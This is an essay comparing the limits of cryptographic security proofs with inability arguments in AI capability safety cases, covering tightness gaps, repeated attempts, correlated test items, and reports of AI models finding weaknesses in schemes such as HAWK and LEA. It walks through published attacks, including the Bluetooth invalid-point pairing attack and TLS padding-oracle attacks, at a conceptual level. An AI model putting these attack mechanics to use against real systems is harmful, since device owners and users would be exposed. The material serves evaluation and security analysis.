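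This loss can correspond to a real attack. A message authentication code is a short tag, computed from a message and a secret key, that shows who sent the message. An attacker can collect the tags of all n users on the same message and try keys at random. Each trial key has n chances to match, so the attacker finds somebody's key about n times sooner. With a million users, the attack still takes about 2¹⁰⁸ trials for 128-bit keys, but only about 2⁶⁰ for 80-bit keys. Koblitz and Menezes list several authentication and encryption schemes that lose a factor of n in security to actual attacks, despite sound proofs for the single-user case.

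A more recent example is FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Like many such schemes, it hashes the message to get the random numbers used in encryption. The usual theorem for this step assumes that ciphertexts are hard to decrypt, and it loses a factor of about the number of hashes the attacker computes. The step also lets an attacker check a guessed message by encrypting it and comparing the result with the ciphertext. Bernstein points out that if 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts are sent to one key of the smallest version, 2⁸⁸ guesses are enough to break one of them. FrodoKEM's designers had claimed that the scheme met its security targets "with a large margin". They have since renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and proposed a patched one.

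Bernstein also mentions MQDSS, a "provably secure" signature scheme that other researchers broke during the American competition for quantum-resistant standards. It would have survived that attack if its designers had chosen parameters large enough to cover the looseness of their proof. Few designers do this, because larger parameters make a scheme slower and everyone else reports speeds for smaller ones.

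### How to read a large gap

Koblitz and Menezes give four possible explanations for a large gap:

1. A tighter proof exists, perhaps after a small change to the scheme.
2. A tight proof exists, but only under stronger assumptions.
3. No tight proof exists, but some convincing informal argument suggests that the scheme doesn't need larger parameters.
4. The gap is real, and there is an attack that exploits it.

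Full-domain hash is an example of the first explanation, and the attack on authentication tags is an example of the fourth. Nobody can tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, so Koblitz and Menezes want designers to assume the fourth until they can rule it out.

Koblitz and Menezes don't treat tightness as a reliable guide to which scheme is better. Suppose the users of an elliptic-curve system can either each pick their own curve or all share a standard one. If they share, recovering a particular user's key reduces tightly to recovering any user's key, but no tight reduction is known for separate curves. Taken literally, the proofs favour sharing, but Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense that sharing a curve would make keys safer.

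Damgård worries less about loose proofs. They don't help anyone choose a key size, but they do rule out efficient attacks that, like Bleichenbacher's, avoid solving the hard problem. In Damgård's experience, design errors usually allow attacks of this kind. A loose proof also doesn't show that longer keys are necessary, because there may be a tight proof that nobody has found yet.

These views conflict less than they seem to once we compare the gap with the hardness of the reference problem. If solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the gap is 2⁶⁰, the proof rules out every attack that takes fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps. That includes an attack of about a million (2²⁰) steps, which a serious design error might allow. The proof doesn't rule out attacks that take between 2⁶⁸ and 2¹²⁸ steps. But when the gap is larger than the hardness of the problem, as with the 768-bit generator, the proof rules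 out no attacks at that size, even those that exploit serious design errors.

A loose theorem can hold even when the security loss is real, so a loose proof isn't evidence that a tight theorem is probably true. Bernstein constructed encryption schemes, covered by the loose theorem, for which taking the random numbers from a hash provably reduces security by nearly the whole factor the theorem allows.

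### The loss in a capability test

The implication claim in a safety case can also be loose. Suppose that any system that succeeds at the threat with probability ε per attempt would, inside the wrapper, pass one trial of the proxy with probability at least ε/L. If an attempt and a trial take equally long, L is the tightness gap.

The planted flaw in a replica network shows how L might arise. Say the replica has 20 entrances, and a capable intruder is equally likely to use any of them. Even an intruder that always gets in will exploit the planted flaw only one time in 20, so L is 20. The evaluators could borrow Coron's idea and plant flaws at ten of the entrances, which would reduce L to 2. (Real intruders have favourite entrances, so the true figure could be much worse.)

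Suppose the model fails all n trials of the proxy. If its true pass rate is p and the trials are independent, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So a model with a pass rate above 1% would pass at least once in more than 95% of such tests, and the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. For n failed trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

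Since ε/L is at most the pass rate, ε is at most 3L/n. With 300 failures:

- If L = 1, the model succeeds at the threat at most 1% of the time.
- If L = 20, the bound is 20%.
- If L = 100, the bound is 100%, and the test has shown nothing.

More trials can make up for a loose implication, as longer keys do in cryptography, but both require more computation. With L = 20, getting back to 1% takes 6,000 trials. If each trial lasted 29 hours, the time OpenAI's Astra needed for its first browser attack, the total running time would be nearly 20 years, though evaluators could run many trials at once. Shorter trials would reduce the total, but a capable system might then run out of time, and L would go up.

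The loss can also be nonlinear. If passing the proxy requires the system to succeed twice in a row at something as hard as the threat, the pass rate may be only ε². Then 300 failures bound the pass rate at 1% but ε only at 10%, because 10% squared is 1%.

L can also be less than 1, which helps the evaluators. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the system has the same independent chance of completing each one. To succeed at the whole attack 1% of the time, it has to complete each step about 63% of the time, so a test of one step would probably reveal its ability within a few attempts. This is the quantitative argument for using a proxy that is easier than the threat, and for the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend. The argument assumes that the attacker can't skip the tested step.

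### Repeated attempts

A low chance of success per attempt can become a high chance over many attempts. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 20% per attempt, ten attempts are enough to reach 89%.

Software lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort, and an attacker looking for any vulnerable company can try a different one each time, as in the multi-user problem. To keep the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.005%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 60,000 trials when L is 1, and 1.2 million when L is 20, and every trial must fail.

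Attempts are often far from independent. If "1%" means the model can break into one company in a hundred and never into the others, then 200 attempts on the same company are no better than one. Defenders may also notice the early attempts and fix the flaw. For some threats, such as making a pathogen, each attempt takes months and costs money. So a developer can't set an acceptable pass rate from the test alone, and also needs to estimate how many attempts real attackers would make and against how many targets.

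### Losses along a chain

When an argument chains several implications together, their losses multiply. If success at the threat implies success at task A with a loss of 5, and success at A implies success at task B with a loss of 5, the loss from the threat to B can be 25.

The cyberattack template of Goemans and colleagues has three links. A model that could help with a hard attack could help with the easiest one, a model that could help with the easiest one could exploit flaws, and a model that could exploit flaws could solve these particular puzzles. If each link loses a factor of 3, the total loss is 27, and 300 failures give a bound of 27%. If each loses a factor of 5, the total is 125 and the bound is 125%, which is useless. Each link may still look reasonable, because a factor of 5 is not absurd for a judgement about hacking skill.

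Lattice cryptography has the same structure, with much larger gaps. One theorem reduces the worst case of a lattice problem to typical instances of learning with errors, and further reductions lead from there to breaking an actual scheme. Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ in the first reduction for one reasonable choice of parameters. At those parameters, the theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound on the work an attack requires unless the worst-case problem takes far more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps. The later reductions widen the gap further.

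### Estimating the loss

In the signature proof, the loss comes from a random choice that the reduction makes, so anyone can calculate it. For a hacking test, L depends on how systems able to carry out the attack would behave when given the puzzle, and in particular on the worst performer, because the bound has to cover every such system. Often no such system exists yet, so L can't be measured.

Evaluators could get partial estimates by recruiting professionals who break into company networks with permission and asking them to do the proxy under test conditions. If 20 out of 20 passed, the pass rate for such people would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. If we assume they almost always succeed at real break-ins, L would be at most about 1.2 for them. Combining this bound with the 95% bound from the model's failures leaves at least 90% confidence in the result. If only half passed, the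 evaluators would learn that the puzzles test something other than breaking into networks.

Models are a closer match. Once a model has done something close to the threat, evaluators can run it on the proxies they used for its predecessors. If the model often fails a proxy, that proxy has a large L, and evaluators should stop using it to clear weaker models. They can also try the whole method on pairs of harmless tasks, where they can measure performance on both, to see how large L tends to be.

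None of this determines L for a new kind of system. A model might be much better at real networks than at puzzles because of how its developer trained it, and then an estimate of L based on human professionals or older models would be too low. Still, a rough estimate with a stated basis is better than the usual practice of leaving L out, which amounts to assuming it is 1.

### Correlated test items

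The n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent trials, which is usually smaller than the total number of trials in a test suite. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 puzzles with ten tries each. If a model that fails a puzzle once would fail it every time, the extra tries add no information, and n is only 30. The bound then rises from 1% to 10%, before multiplying by L.

Usually the truth is somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per puzzle and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten tries and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. A test with no passes gives no information about ρ, because all the outcomes are the same, so the evaluators have to estimate it from other models that pass some of the time. Outcomes on different puzzles can also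 be correlated, for example if one author wrote them all around the same trick.

A fault in the test set-up is the extreme case. If there is a 5% chance that a broken tool makes every trial fail, even a fully capable model has a 5% chance of scoring zero, however many trials the evaluators run. They can reduce that risk by checking that the puzzles are solvable in exactly the set-up the model uses.

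### Putting a number on the whole argument

L and n determine how strong a claim the evidence supports. A decision-maker also wants to know how likely the claim is to be true, given everything that could be wrong with the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out this likelihood for the template of Goemans and colleagues in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

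The paper takes a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which must hold, and calculates how confident we must be in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. If we add up the doubts, the seven components can share a total doubt of 5%, or about 0.7% each. If we instead multiply the confidences as if the components were independent, each confidence must be about 0.993, the seventh root of 0.95. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component.

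Few judgements about AI systems deserve that much confidence. With 95% confidence in each component, which many people would consider high, the product is only 70%. A zero score with a 95% bound would use up the entire allowance for doubt, leaving none for whether the proxy is a good one. At 99.3% confidence, if all n trials fail, the upper bound on the pass rate is about 5/n instead of 3/n, so evaluators need about 500 failures in a row to support a bound of 1%. Statistical confidence isn't quite the same as degree of belief, but the comparison gives the right scale. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

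One proposal is to estimate the components that rest on judgement with a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for eliciting estimates from a panel of experts, using language models as the panel. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it doesn't make them accurate. Models with similar training may share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

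Every step in the fragment must hold for its conclusion to follow, and Barrett and colleagues note that other structures might do better. A developer could support one claim with several different arguments. If two arguments are each 90% reliable, either is enough, and they fail independently, the claim is 99% secure. The developer could also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given amount of damage, and hold it with more confidence. Using several arguments requires that they really be different, because two that rely on the same puzzle scores would both fail if the puzzles were a poor stand-in for the attack.

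## What the definition of the attacker leaves out

Even a tight reduction covers only adversaries that fit the security definition, and real attackers aren't limited to what the definition allows. Suppose a device takes slightly longer to reject some forged messages than others, and the definition gives the adversary no way to measure time. The theorem then doesn't cover an attack that uses these timing differences, so the device can be easy to break even if the proof is correct.

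### One coordinate in Bluetooth

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by radio, and a nearby attacker may be able to change their messages as well as listen. The devices use an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Each device picks a secret number, adds a public starting point to itself that many times, and sends the result to the other device. It then does the same with the point it receives, using the same secret number. Both devices end up with the same point, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out.

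An attacker in the middle could replace both points and agree on a separate key with each device. In the numeric comparison mode, each device therefore hashes the points it sent and received, along with random numbers, and displays six digits of the result. The owner checks that the two screens match. The designers wanted an attacker to have only one chance in a million of passing this check.

Lindell, in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, proved in 2009 that this mode is secure, and did so without random oracles. Nine years later Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, showed how to break it. The actual standard hashes only the x-coordinates, so an attacker can change a y-coordinate without changing the digits on the screens:

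1. The attacker intercepts the point (x, y) that each device sends and passes on (x, 0) instead.
2. Both screens show the same digits, so the owner approves the pairing.
3. Each device adds the point it received to itself. A point with y = 0 cancels itself out, meaning that two copies of it add up to zero.
4. A device whose secret number is even therefore gets zero. A device whose secret number is odd has one copy left over.
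5. If both numbers are even, both devices derive their key from zero, and the attacker can do the same.

That happens 25% of the time, and otherwise the pairing fails. The altered point lies on a curve with a different b from Bluetooth's, but the formulas for adding points don't use b, so the devices report no error.

An attacker who keeps intercepting can raise the success rate to 50%. The first device sends a check value computed from its key, and the attacker can use it to work out whether the key came from zero or from a leftover point. If it came from a leftover point, the attacker guesses which of two keys the other device has and forges a check value to match.

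In Lindell's proof, the devices hash the whole point. Koblitz and Menezes calculate that if real devices had done so, their screens would have shown different digits with probability 0.999999. They trace the mismatch to the proof's treatment of the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates. An abstract group also has no points off the curve, so an attacker in the proof couldn't have sent one. Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, confirm the mismatch and identify another. The standard lets a device use the same point in several pairings, but Lindell relies on the points to tell pairings apart. His theorem may well be true, but it applies to a different protocol from the one Bluetooth devices run.

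A device can stop the attack by checking that each point it receives satisfies the curve's equation. The standard listed this check among three optional precautions. Most manufacturers chose a different one, changing the secret number every few pairings, which doesn't stop this attack. Biham and Neumann tested implementations that included chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel, and none made the check. Rejecting only points with y = 0 would not have stopped a similar attack that uses points that cancel when four copies are added. SC Magazine's *Bluetooth vulnerability could allow man in the middle attacks* reported that the standards body then made the equation check compulsory.

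A proof about one mode can also miss attacks that combine modes. In another Bluetooth mode, the user types a six-digit passkey. Fischlin and Sanina describe an attacker who pairs with one device by numeric comparison and with the other by passkey, and gets the user to type the first device's digits into the second. The user believes the devices have paired with each other, but each has paired with the attacker.

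### Padding and timing in TLS

Older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, attached an authentication tag to each message, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted the blocks in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that attaching a tag and then encrypting with CBC is secure, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. Koblitz and Menezes recount that the proof left out the padding and assumed that every packet starts from a fresh random value.

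The padding can let an attacker learn encrypted data. In CBC, flipping some bits of one encrypted block flips the same bits of the next block when the receiver decrypts it. Suppose an attacker wants to learn the last byte of a block, which is 01010011. The attacker puts that block at the end of a message and tries all 256 patterns of flips on its last byte. The pattern 01010011 turns the byte into 00000000, which TLS accepts as valid padding of length zero. The receiver then checks the tag, finds it wrong and rejects the message. With almost any other pattern, the receiver rejects the padding first. An attacker who can tell the two rejections apart, from the error message or the delay, can learn the secret byte.

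Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux presented an attack of this kind in 2003. TLS 1.1, released in 2006, made the receiver check the tag even when the padding was wrong. The receiver still took slightly longer when it found bad padding, because it had slightly more data to process, but people thought the difference was too small to exploit.

In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved this version secure under a new definition, in which the adversary can't learn why the receiver rejected a message. They warned that the proof might not apply if the adversary could learn this. Two years later Paterson and AlFardan used the small timing difference to attack TLS 1.1. Meanwhile another attack, BEAST, exploited the second thing Krawczyk had simplified, which was that TLS 1.0 started each packet from the last encrypted block of the previous one instead of a fresh random value. TLS dropped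 CBC in 2018.

The 2013 attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem or the paper's claims about it. The paper had stated the condition that mattered, so anyone deciding whether to rely on the proof could ask whether real software met it, whereas Krawczyk had told his readers that their software was safe.

Side-channel attacks use timing, power consumption, error messages or other by-products of a computation. Some cryptographers have tried to include them in the definition of the attacker, for example by letting the attacker learn up to half of the secret key. Koblitz and Menezes consider this hopeless, since nobody can guarantee that a real device leaks less than half. The amount leaked depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker gets. Defences against one side channel can also open another. For example, dummy steps can hide the secret key from someone timing a chip, but an attacker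 who can cause faults in the chip can identify the dummy steps, because a fault in one doesn't change the output.

### Idealised models

Some proofs limit the adversary less openly, by replacing part of the scheme with an idealised version. In the random oracle model, which the full-domain-hash proof relies on, the adversary can't exploit the hash function's code. Koblitz and Menezes report Bernstein's suggestion that such a model is best read as a stipulation that the attack won't use any features of the component.

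The generic group model makes a similar assumption about groups such as elliptic curves. The adversary sees each element of the group as a random label and can combine elements only through a black box. Victor Shoup proved that finding discrete logarithms in this model takes about √q steps in a group with a prime number q of elements, or about 2¹²⁸ steps when q is near 2²⁵⁶. Koblitz and Menezes trust this model less than random oracles. They argue that every group used in cryptography has visible structure for an attacker to use, unlike a well-designed hash function.

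They offer Bluetooth as a warning, though it's a loose example. Lindell's proof of Bluetooth's security also treats the group abstractly, but it doesn't use Shoup's model, and the attack didn't compute any discrete logarithms.

Can a scheme be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function? Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that it can. Roughly, they take a secure signature scheme and add a strange rule. The signer treats each message as a program, runs it with its own text as the input, and hands over the secret key if the output equals the message's hash. With a random oracle the rule is harmless, because nobody can write a program that predicts a random answer. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's own code, which predicts the answer perfectly. (The full construction has extra machinery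 so that the signer can check the output quickly.)

Nobody would build such a signer, and Canetti and colleagues themselves call their schemes "unnatural". They couldn't agree on what followed, so they printed three separate conclusions:

- Canetti called the model a bad abstraction, partly because it cuts the link to the reference problem. Someone could break the real scheme without solving the problem.
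- Goldreich saw a random-oracle proof as a sanity check that rules out some bad designs. He advised leaving such proofs out of papers for the time being, because readers misunderstood them.
- Halevi preferred standards with such a proof to standards without one, but wanted to know why the method seemed to work. One possibility was that attacks existed and nobody had found them yet, which would become less likely with every year that passed without one.

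More than twenty years later, Koblitz and Menezes still knew of no failure of the random oracle model except in contrived schemes that violate obvious cryptographic principles. They also think avoiding random oracles can do harm, because the replacement schemes are often more complicated and sometimes easier to attack through side channels.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov weakened this defence with an attack on the Fiat–Shamir method, which blockchain developers use to prove that a long computation was done correctly. In the interactive version, the prover commits to some claims, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. A cheating prover can prepare for only a few of the possible challenges. Fiat–Shamir removes the verifier by using a hash of the prover's messages as the challenge. This is safe if the hash function behaves like a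 random oracle.

Their attack uses an idea similar to that of Canetti and colleagues, but it works against a standard proof system that people had already used in practice. The prover claims to have run a program and obtained a particular output. That program contains the hash function's code, so it can compute the challenge itself, and the attacker can use this to get a false output accepted. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) presents the result as evidence that ideal models can make people confident in insecure schemes. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* is more sceptical, calling the situations "still highly contrived" and predicting no practical break.

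Both readings are reasonable, because the attack still needs something contrived, but now it is the program, and the scheme is ordinary. Designers can avoid the strange scheme that Canetti and colleagues needed by not building it, whereas in some systems the attacker may be able to supply the program. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any program so that it computes exactly what it did before but lets the attacker prove a false output, so testing what the program computes would not reveal the change. The defence of random oracles therefore still looks good for full-domain-hash signatures, which don't involve running other people's programs, but it is much weaker for proof systems that accept programs from anyone.

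A simpler attack may be enough. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes breaking six proof systems whose code did not always hash the public claim before computing the challenge. An attacker could therefore see the challenge first and then choose a false claim to fit it. As in Bluetooth, the attacker changed something that had been left out of the hash. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) attributes some earlier flaws of this kind to papers that didn't make clear what to hash. It also rates speed "optimizations" that break a proved protocol as a high concern.

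### Generous definitions

Nobody can foresee every attack, so cryptographers try to give the adversary more power than a real attacker is likely to have. The forger in the signature proof can request signatures on any messages it likes, even gibberish that few real signers would agree to sign. A scheme that withstands this forger also withstands an attacker who can't get gibberish signed, because that attacker is just a forger who never requests it. Cryptographers therefore don't have to guess which messages a real attacker could get signed.

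Definitions that give the attacker less power have missed attacks. The usual definitions for symmetric encryption had the attacker submit a whole message before seeing any of it encrypted. But a smart card may encrypt a message one block at a time and return each encrypted block before the next block arrives. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC is insecure against an attacker who chooses each block after seeing the encryption of the previous one.

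Even the generous definition of forgery doesn't cover an attacker who makes his own key. In the earlier example, 9 was a valid signature on a message with hash 14 under the public key N = 55, e = 3. Suppose the message is a winning lottery number and the key is Alice's. Bob can publish his own key with N = 59,035 (which is 5 × 11,807) and e = 5. Because 9⁵ is 59,049, which leaves remainder 14 when divided by 59,035, Alice's signature is also valid under Bob's key (if both keys use the same hash), and Bob can claim the prize. This isn't forgery under the definition, which counts only new messages signed under Alice's key.

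Goldwasser and colleagues proposed that definition in 1984, when no one used digital signatures for online lottery tickets. Koblitz and Menezes report that researchers found this weakness in 2015 in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The weakness would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website. The developers fixed the protocol before launch.

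### What a capability test should supply

Evaluators can be generous too, by giving the model at least the tools, time, information and human help that a real actor would have. A forger can ignore signatures it doesn't need, but extra tools or long documents may distract a model, so evaluators may have to run the test with and without them and count the better score.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the threat definition covers. Suppose evaluators test a model without a web browser. If the threat definition covers only attackers who have no browser, the implication claim can still be true but is narrow. If the definition covers any non-expert, the claim may be false, because a system that needs a browser could carry out the attack with one and fail the test without one.

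The template by Goemans and colleagues defines a threat by its actor, vector and target, which leaves several conditions to fill in.

The template allows less elicitation effort when the actor is less sophisticated. This is risky because a non-expert can download good tools that someone else built. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards to see what tools people attach to similar models, but concede that some people will keep their improvements secret. If the definition covers actors who use such tools but the test leaves the tools out, the implication claim may be false.

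**Information.** A government may have a private database of software flaws and could train the model on it. Evaluators can't run their tests with data they don't have, but they can limit their claim to actors who don't have it either. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively, which helps only if the data would improve the model's performance by less than the safety margin.

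If the threat includes a human partner and the test doesn't, the implication claim can be false. Adding a volunteer to the test may not be enough, since a volunteer may give up on a problem that a criminal would work on for another month.

**Later upgrades** affect the other premise, that the model fails the test task. The implication claim covers any system, so it still applies to a model that someone has improved with better tools or more training. But the failure was measured on the old version, and the improved one might pass. Under the template, the developer keeps monitoring after release and revises the safety case when circumstances change. That helps less with a published model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

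Both premises can be true of a single attempt even if repeated attempts make the risk over a year high. The template doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker makes, and it leaves larger-scale and more frequent attacks to future research. If the safety case says only that the model "cannot" carry out the threat, a reader can't tell whether that covers one attempt or a thousand.

### Narrow claims

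A developer may reply that no test can match every attacker, and that a narrow claim is still useful if the developer says it is narrow. Fischlin and Sanina's work on Bluetooth supports this. They concluded that the full set of pairing modes can't meet the usual definition of secure key agreement, so they proved the weaker result that, under certain assumptions, later connections between two devices are secure if no attacker interferes when the devices first pair. A user can act on that by pairing devices at home instead of in an airport.

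A comparable claim about a model might be that a person with no security training has less than a 1% chance of breaking into a power company in 200 attempts, given three months with the model, a browser and any publicly available tools, but no expert help or unpublished security flaws. A regulator can see that this leaves out criminals who can buy an unpublished flaw, and can ask what protects against them. The developer can also enforce some conditions. A company that runs the model on its own servers can control who trains it further, so a claim that excludes further training by outsiders may be enough. If the company publishes the model, outsiders can train it further, and the same claim leaves out much of the danger.

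This reply works only if the claim is always stated with its conditions. Krawczyk's theorem about TLS was correct under its assumptions, but in the paper's abstract he told users that their software was safe. A safety case can go wrong in the same way if its body limits the attacker to "a non-expert without a browser" and its summary states that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

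## The problem assumed to be hard, and the failed test that takes its place

Even a tight reduction, under a definition that covers every realistic attacker, shows only that one problem is hard if another is. Someone still has to assume that the reference problem is hard. If factoring turned out to be easy, a theorem that forging a signature is as hard as factoring would still be true, but it would no longer give any assurance that signatures are hard to forge. An inability argument depends in the same way on the model's measured failure at the proxy, because even a perfect implication claim is no use if the model could have passed.

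### What makes an assumption worth relying on

The main evidence that a problem is hard is that able people have tried to solve it for a long time and failed. Mathematicians studied factoring long before anyone used it to protect bank transfers, and whoever found a fast method would be famous. More people will try a problem if it is simple to state. "Find the prime factors of N" takes one line, so people who know nothing about cryptography can work on it and can tell when they have succeeded, whereas half a page of special conditions would put most of them off.

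Moni Naor argued in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that it also matters how easily someone could expose a false assumption. Ideally, a sceptic could publish random challenges that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and everyone else could quickly check the solutions. The assumption that factoring is hard meets this standard, because the sceptic can multiply large random primes together, throw the primes away and publish the products. Anyone can then check an answer by multiplying.

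Some assumptions don't qualify, such as the assumption that, roughly, any program able to produce a certain pair of related numbers must "know" a secret exponent that links them. To refute this, a critic would have to exhibit such a program and show that no efficient method can extract the exponent from it, which no published list of challenges could settle.

A designer who can't connect a scheme to any respected problem may be tempted to invent a problem that fits. At the extreme, the designer assumes that nobody can break the scheme and deduces that it is secure, which is valid but gives no evidence of security. Published assumptions are less obviously circular, but Koblitz and Menezes found some that did little more than restate the adversary's task. They quote a warning from Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai that cryptographers may end up with proofs in which "the underlying assumption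 is that the scheme itself is secure". Under such an assumption, breaking a provably secure scheme would no longer imply a mathematical breakthrough.

Invented problems may also look hard because nobody has tried to solve them. Koblitz and Menezes explain that few people would try, because solving such a problem may not break the scheme based on it. The reduction shows that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as the problem, so the problem may be strictly easier. If a researcher solves it, the scheme's promoters can point out that the scheme is still unbroken, then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. The researcher has then spent months on a question that no longer interests anyone. Koblitz and Menezes therefore recommend problems that are equivalent to breaking the scheme, so that any solution also breaks the scheme.

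### How assumptions have failed

Some of these problems were solved quickly once researchers looked at them. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme based on quadratic equations with coefficients drawn from an unusual distribution. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed size and 30 minutes for another. Fouque and colleagues recovered keys in a few seconds for a different scheme meant to provide 128 bits.

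Problems that many experts have examined can fail too. SIKE reached a late round of the competition that NIST, the American standards agency, held for encryption that would resist quantum computers. Then, in 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that, as Anthropic recounts, breaks it completely in an hour on a laptop. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. To make the scheme work, users also had to publish where the map sent certain points, and the attack exploits this information. It doesn't solve the general problem of finding such maps, so, as with Merkle–Hellman, that problem could be hard without protecting the scheme.

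In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a later NIST competition. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker is given two descriptions of such a grid and has to find the transformation that turns one into the other.

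Some grids have symmetries. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's grid could attack the scheme, but they hadn't determined whether the grid had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices.

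The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore the security. But the keys would have to be about twice as long, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. HAWK-256 is also a deliberately weak version that the designers offered as a challenge, and the attack remains impractical against larger keys. The attack should worry designers because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools were already in the literature, but experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without putting them together.

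Less popular designs have probably had even less scrutiny than their reputations suggest. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed about 2⁸⁶ steps. Anthropic reports that Claude found an attack on 13 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but anyone relying on the published attacks would have greatly overestimated how hard 13 rounds are to break.

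An assumption can also be false without making any key less safe. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the basis for every hardness result that depended on it. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The quantum attack on structured lattices that Anthropic released on November 30 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers. Both results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, but a user needs an assumption about one particular size.

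### The December announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical and don't come from mistakes in anyone's software. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the American government had briefed, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

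Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. But the companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. ABC News reports in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) that American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031.

If any of the affected algorithms came with a security proof, the proof may still be correct. But the weaknesses always existed, so the assumption behind the proof was always false or weaker than people thought, and the theorem never guaranteed as much as its users believed. Years of failed attacks were reasonable evidence for the assumption, but they led people to the wrong conclusion.

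Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that a record of failed attacks is valuable evidence. She says that systems deserve confidence only if they have withstood rigorous scrutiny and can change when someone finds a weakness, so a mere absence of attacks isn't enough. Her company sells encryption products, but this is also the mainstream view. On this view, AI improves the evidence, because an algorithm that survives a strong model's serious attempt to break it has passed a harder test than before.

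CIRG reasons this way about lattices. Anthropic's models made no new progress with ordinary computers against mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured, or with quantum computers against unstructured ones. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. That seems right, since the same company had just found an attack on the structured ones, so its failure was not due to a lack of ability or interest. CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they spent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a failed attempt was serious.

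### A record that starts again with every model

In an inability argument, the model's measured failure on the proxy task takes the place of the hardness assumption. The developer needs to claim only that this one model can't do the task, not that the task is hard for every possible program. This is a much weaker claim than the claim that factoring is hard, and evaluators can test it directly because they can run the model.

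But there is also much less evidence. Cryptographers have attacked RSA since the 1970s, and each year they fail to break it adds to the evidence that breaking it is hard. Evaluators may have only a few weeks before a release to draw out a model's best performance. When the next model arrives, most of their evidence is out of date, because the developer built the new model to succeed where the old one failed. Evaluators can reuse their prompts and tools, but they need new evidence that the model fails.

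Far fewer people take part, too, because usually only the developer's staff and a few invited testers can work with an unreleased model that has no safeguards, while anyone can try to factor a number. Keeping puzzles private, as Irregular does, also excludes people who might have found a better way to get a model to solve them.

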